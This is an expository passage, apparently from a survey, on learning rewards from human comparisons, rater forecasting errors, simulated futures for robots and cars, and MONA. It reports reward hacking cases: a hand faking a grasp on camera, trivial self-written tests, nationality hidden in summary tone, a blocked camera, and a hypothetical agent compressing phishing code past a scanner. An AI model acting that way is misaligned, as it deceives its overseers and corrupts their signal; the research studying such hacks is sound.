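Suppose the row ends in a wall, but a rater believes it doesn't. If β is 1 in the choice rule, a 3-point gap means this rater picks clip A 95% of the time.

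A developer who assumes that raters judge by partial return has no term for the future and must attribute the whole gap to the moves themselves. The step left then appears to be worth 3 points more than the two steps right, when it is really worth only 1 point more, so the robot learns to go left.

A developer who assumes regret knows about the wall and assumes that the rater does too. But the rater thinks left is the best move in cells 1, 2 and 3, and in cell 1 moving left means pushing against the wall. On the true map, that move is best only if pushing against the wall is rewarded, so the developer's method infers such a reward. The trained robot goes to cell 1 and pushes against the wall forever.

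With bootstrapped return, the developer can explain the choice by a high V for cell 1. The developer can't tell from a single choice between A and B whether the rater likes the move or the place it leads to. But if the rater also compares two clips that both end in cell 1, one starting in cell 2 and the other in cell 3, V(1) cancels out, and the remaining gap of 1 point must be the penalty for a move. The developer can then work out from the first comparison that the rater values cell 1 at 2 points more than cell 4. Clips of the robot reaching the treasure let the developer work out its worth in the same way. The developer can now discard V, keep the rewards and let the robot plan with the true map, so that it goes right.

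Marklund and Van Roy also work out what happens when the developer assumes the wrong model of the rater. Fitting bootstrapped return still recovers the goals of a rater who uses partial return, because such a rater has a V of zero everywhere. None of the three models reliably recovers the goals of a rater who judges by regret with a false map. This rater approves completely when the robot pushes against the wall, because on their map the move leads to the treasure. A rater who uses bootstrapped return looks at where the robot ended up, and sees that it is still in cell 1 and has lost one point.

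Partial return has a further problem even when raters follow it exactly. If every move earned 2 more points, so that the robot gained 1 point per move instead of losing 1, it would do best to wander around forever. But when both clips have the same number of moves, the extra points cancel out, and the developer can't tell the two sets of rewards apart.

Ranking by partial return can hide the best action when outcomes depend on chance, too. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a robot can take a safe action worth nothing or a risky one that is equally likely to win something or lose 10 points. The risk is worth taking only if the win is worth more than 10. But a perfectly consistent rater who judges by partial return ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether the win is worth 9 points or 11, so the developer can't tell which action the robot should take. If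 the win is worth 11, a rater who judges by regret prefers the risky action even in the clip where it loses. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited choices from such a rater, the developer can always recover the best behavior.

The proof assumes that raters recognize the best actions and ignore luck, but the students in Baron and Hershey's roulette experiment didn't ignore it.

### The Alignment Theorem

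Marklund and Van Roy's main result, the Alignment Theorem, gives conditions under which false beliefs don't prevent a developer from learning a rater's goals. It has two axioms:

1. Some reward function describes the rater's goals. Given two possible futures, each a set of endless trajectories with probabilities, the rater prefers the one with the higher expected total reward.
2. The rater has a fixed idea of how the world works and how the robot will act. They prefer clip A to clip B exactly when they would prefer the endless future that starts with A, and continues in the way they imagine, to the one that starts with B. In this imagined future, the share of time the robot eventually spends in each situation must not depend on the clip.

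If both conditions hold, some pair of functions r and V gives bootstrapped returns that match all the rater's choices between clips. In every such pair, r correctly describes the rater's goals, even if the rater's beliefs are false.

The proof uses the long-run average reward r̄ that the rater expects per step. Measured against this average, a clip and its imagined future are worth

(r_0 − r̄) + … + (r_(T−1) − r̄) + V(s_T)

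A false belief can change only V and r̄. Subtracting the same r̄ from every step doesn't change which endless future has the higher total, so r − r̄ describes the same goals as r.

The condition at the end of the second axiom excludes raters who think events in a clip can permanently change the robot's prospects, such as a rater who believes that a robot that falls down the stairs will never work again. The researchers show that adding artificial states to the mathematics can accommodate some cases that break the axiom, such as the rater who ignores the future. The theorem also assumes that the rater sees everything that matters in the clip.

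Another limit, which matters more for delayed consequences, is that the developer can learn the reward only for situations that appear in the clips. When a robot cleans a table with a fluid that will dull the varnish in a month, a rater's worry about the varnish lowers V for the clean table. If no clip shows dull varnish, a developer who discards V also discards the only sign that the rater cares about the varnish.

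The theorem doesn't correct every forecasting error either. A rater who exaggerates how much a scratched table will bother its owner will also mark down clips in which the scratch is visible. The exaggeration then becomes part of r, and the developer will treat it as a goal.

Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on two simulated raters who wanted a robot to reach the corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew about the walls, and the other believed the robot could pass through them and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same reward function from either rater's choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That many comparisons would take a person almost 17 hours at four seconds each, which is roughly the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors.

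Learning was slower when the simulated rater put more weight on the future, and faster when both clips ended in the same cell. Such pairs also help when raters disagree. The theorem concerns a single rater, but developers usually combine choices from many people with different beliefs, and V cancels out for every rater when both clips end in the same situation. With a real robot, though, it may be hard to find clips that end in exactly the same way.

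### How people choose between clips

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret on people recruited online. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid, earning 50 points for reaching the destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep. The researchers described the points as money. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After excluding people who misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

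Regret fit these choices better than partial return did. The average loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. The improvement is small, and neither model predicts individual choices well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that did more to improve the van's prospects.

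The researchers also trained simulated vans on the choices. With about 180 choices or more, both models always produced nearly optimal driving, and with fewer, the regret model did so more often. Some of the pairs had been collected only to help the partial return model. Without those pairs, that model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

The control groups in later experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues support the same conclusion. In four experiments without chance, regret predicted between 56% and 73% of the control group's choices, while partial return predicted between 49% and 60%. In a fifth, where some moves sent the van to a random place, regret predicted 66% of choices and a score that also counted good and bad luck predicted 68%. So people look beyond the end of the clip, but it is less clear whether they judge the decision or the situation it happened to lead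 to.

All these participants learned the map and rewards before making any choices. The studies therefore show that people take the future into account, but they don't show what happens when people are wrong about it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left bootstrapped return to future work. Researchers could test it by telling half the participants that the grid wraps around, then checking whether the method recovers the same rewards from both groups.

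Training based on partial return often works, even if people don't follow partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. When raters judge by regret and the developer assumes partial return, the learned rewards are actually estimates of each action's regret, with the sign reversed. In the row of seven cells, a rater with the correct map would teach the robot that a move right is worth 0 and a move left from cell 2 is worth −2. A robot that maximizes these numbers still goes to the treasure.

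This can fail if the estimates are wrong. If a step right followed by a step left added up to +0.5, the robot could get a higher total by going back and forth forever than by finishing. If the rater has a false map, the regret being estimated is regret on that map, so the robot would go to the wall even if the estimates were perfect.

### Getting raters to follow the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried changing how raters choose instead of changing the preference model. If a developer's method assumes partial return, for example, raters could learn to choose by partial return. The researchers tested three ways to do this, mostly using the same delivery game.

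In the first experiment, the researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of the two scores and had them practice with feedback. For regret, people learned to work out the highest final score the van could still reach. In the third, the researchers changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to encourage judging by partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to encourage judging by regret.

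The table shows how often people chose the clip that the intended score favored.

| Change | Intended score | Control group | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the score | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
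| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Different question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Different question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing raters the score had a large effect, but a developer can't do this in practice because calculating the score requires the reward function, which the developer is trying to learn. Training raters is more practical. To test whether the training would transfer to a different task, the researchers taught people in the delivery game and then had them judge clips from a space game with different rewards. Training in partial return transferred to the space game, but training in regret did not.

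The researchers suspect people were tired. On seven-point scales, those trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained in partial return (2.4 versus 1.2) and thought they were worse at working out their score (4.6 versus 6.0). There was also less room for improvement, because the control group already followed regret 73% of the time. No group in the table followed it more than 76% of the time.

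Changing the question is the easiest option, but it made a clear difference only for partial return. In the version of the game with random moves, asking about decision-making lowered agreement with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

These experiments were small, with about 40 people in each group that saw the scores, ten in each training group and nine in each question group. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the first training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for poor understanding or attention. Their significance tests counted choices instead of people. Ten people making 50 choices each provide less evidence than 500 people making one choice each, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest.

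The question about immediate outcomes is the most interesting of these changes for a developer worried about bad forecasts, because it asks raters not to forecast at all. If they all complied, their false beliefs about the future would no longer matter. But about a third of the choices still went against partial return, and raters continued to favor clips that improved the van's prospects. Even those trained to use partial return rated how often they agreed with it at only 4.2 out of 7, while those trained to use regret rated their rule 6.3.

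Getting raters to follow the model also isn't enough. People trained in partial return made choices that led to comparatively poor driving, apparently because too few pairs included a clip in which the van finished early. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of that kind, the driving improved. A developer who asks only about immediate outcomes therefore has to make sure the clips show the important ones.

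### When raters misread what the robot did

A clip can also mislead raters about what has already happened, as a software agent's log can. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stayed in front of the ball without touching it. On video this looked like a grasp, so raters approved.

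Lang and Forré suggest giving the credit to what the rater thought had happened. They describe a clip by its features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball, and assume that the rater adds up what each feature is worth:

rater's score = sum over features of (believed amount × worth)

true value = sum over features of (actual amount × worth)

Suppose a rater gives 10 points to the clip of the hand in front of the ball, and the developer knows the rater thought the hand was holding it. The developer can then conclude that the rater values holding the ball at 10 points. The hand wasn't holding it, so the clip's true value is zero, and the robot trained on that value learns to grasp the ball instead of only appearing to.

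This doesn't always reveal everything the rater cares about. Suppose the hand sometimes squeezes too hard and dents the ball, which the rater would consider 4 points worse. If the rater never notices a dent, the scores can't show how bad dents are. A single clip in which the rater sees the robot holding a dented ball and gives it 6 points is enough to show this.

Lang and Forré turn this into a general condition. The developer can work out the true value of every trajectory if that trajectory's actual features are a weighted sum of the features that raters believe they see in various clips. They call a model of the rater's beliefs complete when it leaves no uncertainty about the true values.

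Lang and Forré's approach extends Lang and colleagues' model, in which the rater has a probability for every possible sequence of events. Features are more realistic, since nobody assigns probabilities to whole sequences. But the work is purely theoretical, and it assumes that raters can give exact scores and that the developer knows what they believe. Lang and Forré relax the assumption about beliefs, because nobody could write down everything a person believes. The developer's model may use different features from the rater's, as long as it can represent every set of values and scores that the rater's real beliefs allow. They suggest building such a model from a large AI model's internal representations, but they haven't tested this.

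Marklund and Van Roy suggest combining bootstrapped return with a model of what raters can't see. A rater might wrongly think that a robot hand is holding a ball and expect it to put the ball in a box. Correcting only the rater's forecast would still credit the robot with a grasp that never happened.

### Recent work on regret and imperfect maps

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies regret to text. The researchers argue that someone who reads half of a solution to a mathematics problem imagines how it will continue and compares it with other approaches the writer could have taken. Their training method improved results on mathematics problems and on existing sets of human preferences. These improvements show that the method is useful, but not that raters think this way, a claim for which the researchers rely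 on earlier psychology.

They also define regret differently. Knox and colleagues assume that everything after the action goes as well as possible, while Kim and colleagues assume that whoever took the action continues in their usual way. In the row of cells, a step right from cell 2 has no regret under the first definition, because the robot could reach the treasure in four more moves. If the robot tends to wander and usually needs ten, the step has a regret of 6 under the second. A rater who has watched the robot wander may well expect it to continue, so the second definition could fit such raters better. But it would also count the robot's later mistakes as part of a good move's regret.

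Separating goals from beliefs only helps if the robot can forecast better than the rater. A robot with the correct goal of reaching the treasure will still go left if its model of the world wrongly has the row wrapping around. An inaccurate model can also cause errors earlier, while the developer is learning the rewards. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learning system that can't observe the true situation directly and has to infer it from incomplete observations, using a model learned from data.

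They prove a limit on the error in the learned rewards and divide it into separate parts. One comes from having too few comparisons and shrinks as raters make more of them. Another comes from the inaccurate model, and further comparisons don't reduce it. (A third comes from a technical adjustment that keeps the calculation stable.)

The guarantee requires that mistakes about the situation fade over time instead of building up. The condition is

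(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

where κ_P measures how much the possible next situations overlap when the system starts from different situations, and κ_Φ measures how much the observations overlap. Both lie between 0 and 1. If κ_P is 0.5 and κ_Φ is 0.8, the left side is 0.8 and the guarantee holds. But a robot can't cross a room in a single step, so its possible next positions from opposite corners don't overlap at all. That makes κ_P zero and the left side at least 1, whatever the value of κ_Φ.

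So if the situation includes the robot's position, the guarantee doesn't cover an ordinary moving robot. The errors might still fade, because the guarantee's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Zolnouri and Cayci tested their results only on artificial data. A developer who checks a real robot's model against recorded moves should focus on walls, stairs and other places where a wrong prediction would be harmful.

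## Showing raters simulated futures of robots and vehicles

A developer with a good model of how a robot's movements affect the world can also turn the model's predictions into videos for people to rate, similar to how customers in RLHS rated advice after a simulated purchase. For robots and cars, simulation has the further advantage that people can rate a fall or a crash without a real one happening.

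### Rating accidents that never happen

A robot that learns by trial and error has to take unsafe actions, such as driving off a cliff, to learn that they are unsafe. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to avoid this, called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). The method first trains a world model on recordings of the robot moving around. It then uses the world model to generate trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The method trains a reward model on these labels, and the robot plans its movements using both models.

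Most invented trajectories would teach the reward model very little, so ReQueST searches for four useful kinds:

- Trajectories on which several versions of the reward model disagree, since a label is likely to change their predictions.
- Trajectories with a very high predicted reward, which reveal behavior that the reward model overrates.
- Trajectories with a very low predicted reward, which add examples of danger.
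- Trajectories unlike any that the person has already labeled.

An unlimited search can produce scenes that nobody understands. The method therefore looks for the trajectory τ with the highest value of

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful a label would be, p is the trajectory's probability under the world model, and λ sets how much realism counts. The best λ depends on the task. In a car racing game, the method worked best when it used only trajectories the car could really follow. In a simple navigation task, it had to include impossible ones, because the robot's usual starting point was far from the trap it needed to learn about.

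In the navigation task, the reward model learned to recognize every unsafe position, and the trained robot never entered the trap. Methods that used labels only for real trajectories never learned to recognize the trap, and their robots failed 75% of the time when they started near it. But a program with access to the right answers supplied all the labels, so these experiments don't show how well human raters would do.

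With ReQueST, a rater can also label a robot in a trap as unsafe without knowing how likely the robot is to end up there, because the world model estimates that when the robot plans. Seeing many simulated accidents may make accidents seem more common, but that matters less when the rater judges only how bad they are.

### Testing the method with people

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tested ReQueST with paid contractors. An agent in a simulated 3D arena had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena.

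Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to avoid danger, and the world model learned from their recordings. Rating the videos it generated took another 10 hours, with one contractor in each of two rounds. For each subsecond clip, the contractor drew a curve rating how good each moment was from −1 to 1. The instructions were to raise the curve as the agent approached an apple and drop it below zero when the agent was near the edge.

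An agent trained with a standard learning method fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved between a third and a twentieth as many falls, all of them by contractors who made mistakes while exploring the arena. The ReQueST agent was less capable, though, eating two apples on average while the standard agent ate all three.

The curves were much more useful than simple labels. When contractors could only mark moments as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent barely ate one apple, partly because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an agent eating anything. But the curves gave reward for being close to an apple, so an agent trained on them alone would have earned the most reward by standing next to one forever. The researchers had to add an automatic bonus for eating it.

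Rahtz and colleagues also repeated the whole process without any recordings of falls, and the agent stayed about as safe. The contractors' low scores near the edge seem to have been enough to teach it to avoid falling. This works only if there are warning signs before an accident. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, for example, is safe until it lets go. The researchers suggest that the world model might learn about such accidents from dropped plastic cups.

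Contractors needed very little foresight in this experiment, since the instructions told them what to reward and a fall happens immediately. The results are good evidence that people can give useful ratings of generated video, but weaker evidence about delayed consequences, because each clip lasted less than a second.

### Replaying a driver's takeover

Companies often test self-driving cars with a trained operator who can take control at any time. An operator who takes over for safety is giving a kind of foresight rating, a judgment that what the car is about to do is too risky. Because the takeover prevents that action, the developer needs a simulation to find out what would have happened.

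Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the self-driving car company Waymo does this:

1. The simulation starts with the car's position, speed and sensor data from just before the takeover, and the car's software continues driving.
2. A program checks whether the simulated car would overlap with the recorded position of another road user.
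3. If it would, a model of human reactions replaces that road user's recorded movements, and the program checks again.

The third step prevents false alarms. Suppose the car starts slowing for a pedestrian, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and takes over to maintain speed, so the driver behind never has to brake. If the simulated car slows down while the car behind follows its recorded path, the two will appear to collide, although a real driver would probably have braked. Some simulations still have this weakness. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), for example, the other vehicle follows a predetermined path whatever the self-driving car does.

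Waymo recorded 18 real contacts in 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix. Its simulations showed another 29 that operators had probably prevented, or about one every 210,000 miles. An airbag would be expected to open in the eight most serious events. Five of these were simulated, so a record of real collisions would have left out most of them.

In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the simulation showed no contact. Most takeovers had nothing to do with safety, so this doesn't mean that operators were too cautious. A takeover can also be right even if no crash would have followed without it.

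Waymo's published results used only one human reaction for each situation, which can hide a risk. Suppose a crash happens if the driver behind takes more than two seconds to brake, and 5% of drivers do. A model in which everyone brakes after one second would predict no crashes in 200 such cases, when about 10 should be expected. A developer who treated all 200 takeovers as mistakes would teach the car to keep taking the risk. It would be better to simulate each case with many reaction times and record how often it ends in a crash. Schwall and colleagues mention this option but chose the simpler method for transparency.

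### What people like once they are in the car

Simulation can also show people what an action feels like. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether people want a self-driving car to drive the way they do. Each of 15 students first drove a simulated route with a steering wheel and pedals. On a later day, they rode as passengers through parts of the route in four styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another student's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and didn't tell the students that one of the styles was their own.

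The students tended to prefer a more defensive driving style than their own. They also tended to think the style they preferred was their own, but the style they took for their own correlated little with their actual style. So a developer who copies how people drive will probably build a car that is too aggressive for them, even if they ask for a car that drives like they do.

The study was small. It compared how students drove, how they thought they drove and what they liked as passengers, but it didn't ask them beforehand which style they wanted. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a later simulator study, had a similar result. Its participants often failed to recognize their own style and generally rated it below two gentler or more regular alternatives.

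Raters still have to do some forecasting after the ride. Basu and colleagues asked students how much they would like each style for everyday use, but no ride lasted more than about four minutes. Someone who enjoys a cautious car for four minutes may tire of it on the way to work. The 2024 study also suggests that people may accept more aggressive driving as they come to trust the technology.

### Comparing predicted video with real robots

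Many recent world models for robots generate video directly. The robot's control software chooses a short series of movements, the world model generates a video of the result, and the software uses the last frame to choose the next movements. *World Model for Robot Learning*, a survey of the field by Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that a plausible video has limited value if it doesn't follow from the robot's actions. One way to check this is to have people mark which videos show the robot succeeding, then compare the success rate in the videos with the real robot's.

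Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *PiL-World*, did this for a two-armed robot. Three judges scored both the real runs and the predicted ones. Across several tasks and versions of the control software, the two success rates had a correlation of 0.94. For one version, the researchers also compared their world model with an earlier one, Ctrl-World:

| Task | Success on the real robot | Success in PiL-World's video | Success in Ctrl-World's video |
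|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cubes | 83.3% | 68.3% | 11.5% |
| Stacking bowls | 96.7% | 92.5% | 24.1% |
| Stacking blocks | 50.0% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

PiL-World's success rates were too low by 12 points on average, and Ctrl-World's by 63. Yet Ctrl-World's rates have a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones across these three tasks, because both put the tasks in the same order. Three tasks are far too few for a reliable correlation, but they show that even when the correlation is high and the video can help rank tasks or robots, a rater may not be able to learn from it how often the robot succeeds.

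Alzayer, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling*, report an even higher correlation, 0.982, but they compared their videos with a conventional simulator instead of real robots. Their videos erred in the opposite direction, showing success too often, even though raters marked a video as a failure if an object moved without the robot touching it. When the researchers compared videos with 20 real runs of each of four tasks, the videos again showed too much progress. Both teams had included failed attempts in the training data, so this precaution doesn't guarantee accurate success rates.

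### Why realistic video can be wrong

A gripper that closes a centimeter too far to the left may miss a cube or push it away. This movement differs so little from a successful grasp that a world model can generate nearly the same realistic video for both. Alzayer and colleagues note that their model learns correlations rather than causes. If most recordings of a closing gripper end with a lifted cube, such a model may show the cube rising after a miss.

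*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) presents a training method that addresses this. The researchers recorded robots while adding small random changes to their movements and logging each change. They then trained the world model so that its videos responded to these changes as the real scenes had. For example, if stronger pushes moved objects farther in the recordings, they should also do so in the generated videos. Matching only the average appearance of real videos would not be enough, because a model could swap left and right movements and still get the average position correct.

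This raised the correlation between predicted and real success from 0.47 to 0.79 for one world model, DreamDojo, on a single-armed robot, and from 0.30 to 0.69 for another, Cosmos3, on a two-armed robot. People judged success in the videos. The test on each robot used only two tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The results also show that raters who trust a prediction because it looks real may be trusting the wrong one. On the two-armed robot, the original DreamDojo produced much more realistic video than Ctrl-World by a standard measure (183 versus 396, where lower is better), but its correlation with real success was slightly lower (0.33 versus 0.40).

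### How a simulator's errors reach the rating

Suppose a robot that carries two porcelain cups at once drops one 5% of the time, too often to be worth the time saved, but only 1% of the world model's videos show a drop. As with the simulated file deletions, a rater who counts the drops correctly can still approve a bad action. Asking more raters won't fix this if they all watch videos from the same model.

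Simulations that show success too rarely can also lead raters to reject useful actions. If stacking blocks saves three minutes when it works and wastes two when it doesn't, it saves 0.5 minutes on average at the real success rate of 50%. At PiL-World's simulated rate of 33.3%, it appears to waste 0.33 minutes on average, so the rater rejects it.

Choosing the best of several predictions makes overestimates more likely. Suppose a robot has 10 possible ways to grip a cup, each of which works 70% of the time, and the predicted success rates are off by random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the 10 predictions will be about 85%. If the developer shows raters only that one, the raters will be too optimistic, even though the predictions are right on average.

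A developer can compare predictions with real runs and correct for the difference, but one correction may not fit every task. Adding 12 points to each of PiL-World's predicted success rates would bring cube sorting to within three points of the real figure. But block stacking would still be almost five points too low, and bowl stacking would have an impossible success rate of 104.5%.

Raters can catch some errors in simulated videos. The judges in Ma and colleagues' study also marked the first frame in which something clearly impossible happened, such as an object disappearing. On average, that frame came 70% of the way through PiL-World's videos, but only 43% when the robot stacked blocks. A developer could ask raters to mark this point and ignore everything after it. But this wouldn't reveal accidents that the simulation left out, because a video in which the robot doesn't drop the cup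 looks normal.

### Asking which future is more realistic

People's ability to spot impossible events could also help repair the world model. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze in which a faulty world model lets a robot pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. A rater asked which route is better for the task may choose the shorter one and reinforce the mistake, but would probably choose the longer one if asked which is more realistic.

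The method uses the standard choice rule but replaces an option's worth with its probability under the world model:

P(A judged more realistic than B) = σ(ℓ_A − ℓ_B)

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives to what happens in each clip. Training adjusts the world model until it gives realistic clips a higher probability than unrealistic ones. In RENEW, raters mostly judge clips of situations where several versions of the world model disagree, since errors are more likely there.

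A world model learned from such comparisons alone needed about a million of them to match one learned from 1,000 recorded moves. At four seconds each, that would take over 1,100 hours. Repairing an existing model took far fewer. In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of moves the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the comparisons started from randomly chosen positions. But a program that knew the correct moves made all the comparisons, so the method still needs to be tested with people, who would make mistakes.

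Training a world model on realism comparisons may also work badly for rare accidents. Suppose raters compare a video in which the robot carries two cups safely with one in which it drops a cup. If the true chances are 95% and 5%, the training rule assumes raters will pick the safe video 95% of the time. But most people asked which video is more realistic will pick the more likely one. If they always do, training will push the probability of a drop toward zero, removing from the world model the kind of loss raters tend to overlook. To avoid this, a developer could use realism comparisons only to remove impossible events and take the frequency of accidents from real runs.

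AI evaluators can compare predicted futures too. *Learning Robotic World Models with Semantic and Visual Feedback* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a world model partly on an AI evaluator's judgments of which video showed more progress on the task. By the argument in RENEW, this could teach the world model to show too much success. However, the training gave three times as much weight to how closely each video matched a recording of what happened as it gave to the evaluator's judgments, which should limit the problem.

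### Whether predicted futures improve ratings

None of these studies compares people's ratings of the same physical actions with and without seeing a predicted future. Ma and colleagues' judges scored real and predicted runs, which tests how accurate the videos are but not whether people would forecast worse without them.

The 154 starting scenes in PiL-World's three tasks have known results on the real robot and would be enough for a first test. One group of raters could estimate the chance of success from only the starting scene and the planned movement, while another group also watched the predicted video. If the first group's estimates for stacking blocks averaged 45%, they would be closer to the real 50% than PiL-World's 33.3%. In that case, showing people the video might make their ratings worse.

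## When training should reward the forecast instead of the outcome

When raters see what happened, or what a simulator predicts will happen, the outcome becomes part of the reward. An agent that takes many steps can then learn to use its early steps to make the outcome look better than it is, and a more accurate simulator won't prevent this. That risk is the best reason to keep raters' forecasts in the training signal, despite their errors.

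### Routes nobody would have approved

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes outcome reward as the usual method for agents that take many steps. The developer scores the final result, and training spreads that score over every step before it. Training therefore reinforces whatever led to a high score, including steps no rater would have accepted. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), an agent learning to navigate screens got most of its reward for its final output and found a loophole instead of learning the right clicks.

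Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a system gets a high reward in a way its developer wouldn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step hacks, such as a chatbot's false claim about a television, from multi-step hacks, which require at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. In a hypothetical example from the paper, an agent learns to make money by sending phishing emails, until a scanner catches the malicious code. If the developer trains the agent against the scanner, it may learn to compress the code first so that the scanner misses it.

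The best argument for outcome reward is that it can teach an agent strategies people wouldn't have thought of. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later called brilliant. But the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward only approximates what the developer wants, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the scoring, and raters often can't tell which.

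Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained small language models on simple grid games with a visible score and a hidden one that measured what the designers wanted. Training widened the gap between the two scores, and dividing the credit more finely among the steps didn't fix it.

### How MONA works

Farquhar and colleagues' method is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. It makes the training short-sighted and leaves the foresight to the rater, whom they call an overseer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action at step t that maximizes the expected value of

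r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ again sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces everything after the first term with a forecast:

r_t + A_t

A_t is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. The training works like this:

1. The agent works through the task as usual.
2. The overseer scores each action without using what it actually led to.
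3. The developer splits the recording into single steps and treats each one as a complete task.
4. Training makes actions with a high r_t + A_t more likely.

The overseer can ask the agent for its reasons or spend weeks researching the likely consequences, but mustn't check the result.

Suppose a cleanup agent first writes a checklist of files that must survive, then deletes folders. The overseer scores the checklist, and a program scores the cleanup by how much space it freed without losing anything on the list. (The numbers are invented.)

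| First step | Score for the checklist | Later score for the cleanup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough checklist | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Short checklist | 2 | 9 | 11 |

Ordinary training compares the totals (with γ at 1), so the agent learns to write a short checklist and delete nearly everything else. MONA compares only the scores for the checklist step, 3 and 2, so the agent learns to write a thorough checklist and then clean up as well as it can. Both methods use the same scores for the same steps, so rating every step is not enough to prevent the hack if the later reward still counts toward the earlier step.

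### Three experiments and a null result

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks designed to make multi-step hacking possible. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024.

In the first, the agent wrote 10 tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test 10 times, using a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. It scored lower on its own tests than the ordinary agent did, but higher on a separate set of good tests that neither agent had seen.

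The second task was to judge loan applications without considering nationality. The agent first summarized an application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then decided using only the summary. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

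The ordinary agent's score was nearly perfect. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and switching nationalities made no difference. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary agent still hid it in the tone. This suggests that the penalty mattered little, and that MONA worked mainly because it didn't use the reward for the decision to train the summary.

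In the third task, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both for double the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original team's released data, that the ordinary agent ended up hacking the task 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never did, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA also worked on an agent that had already learned to block the camera, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

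A fourth task was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude across a series of auctions, but the bidders didn't learn to reliably, so there was no reliable collusion for MONA to prevent.

In all three successful experiments, the MONA agents gave up only reward that the developer didn't want them to have, so the experiments don't show how many useful strategies MONA would miss because an overseer didn't see their value. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) gives some idea of how much those strategies could matter. It reports that a small open model trained with outcome reward alone reached the top of the leaderboard for AppWorld, a test of agents that use everyday apps. Nobody appears to have trained a MONA agent on the same tasks.

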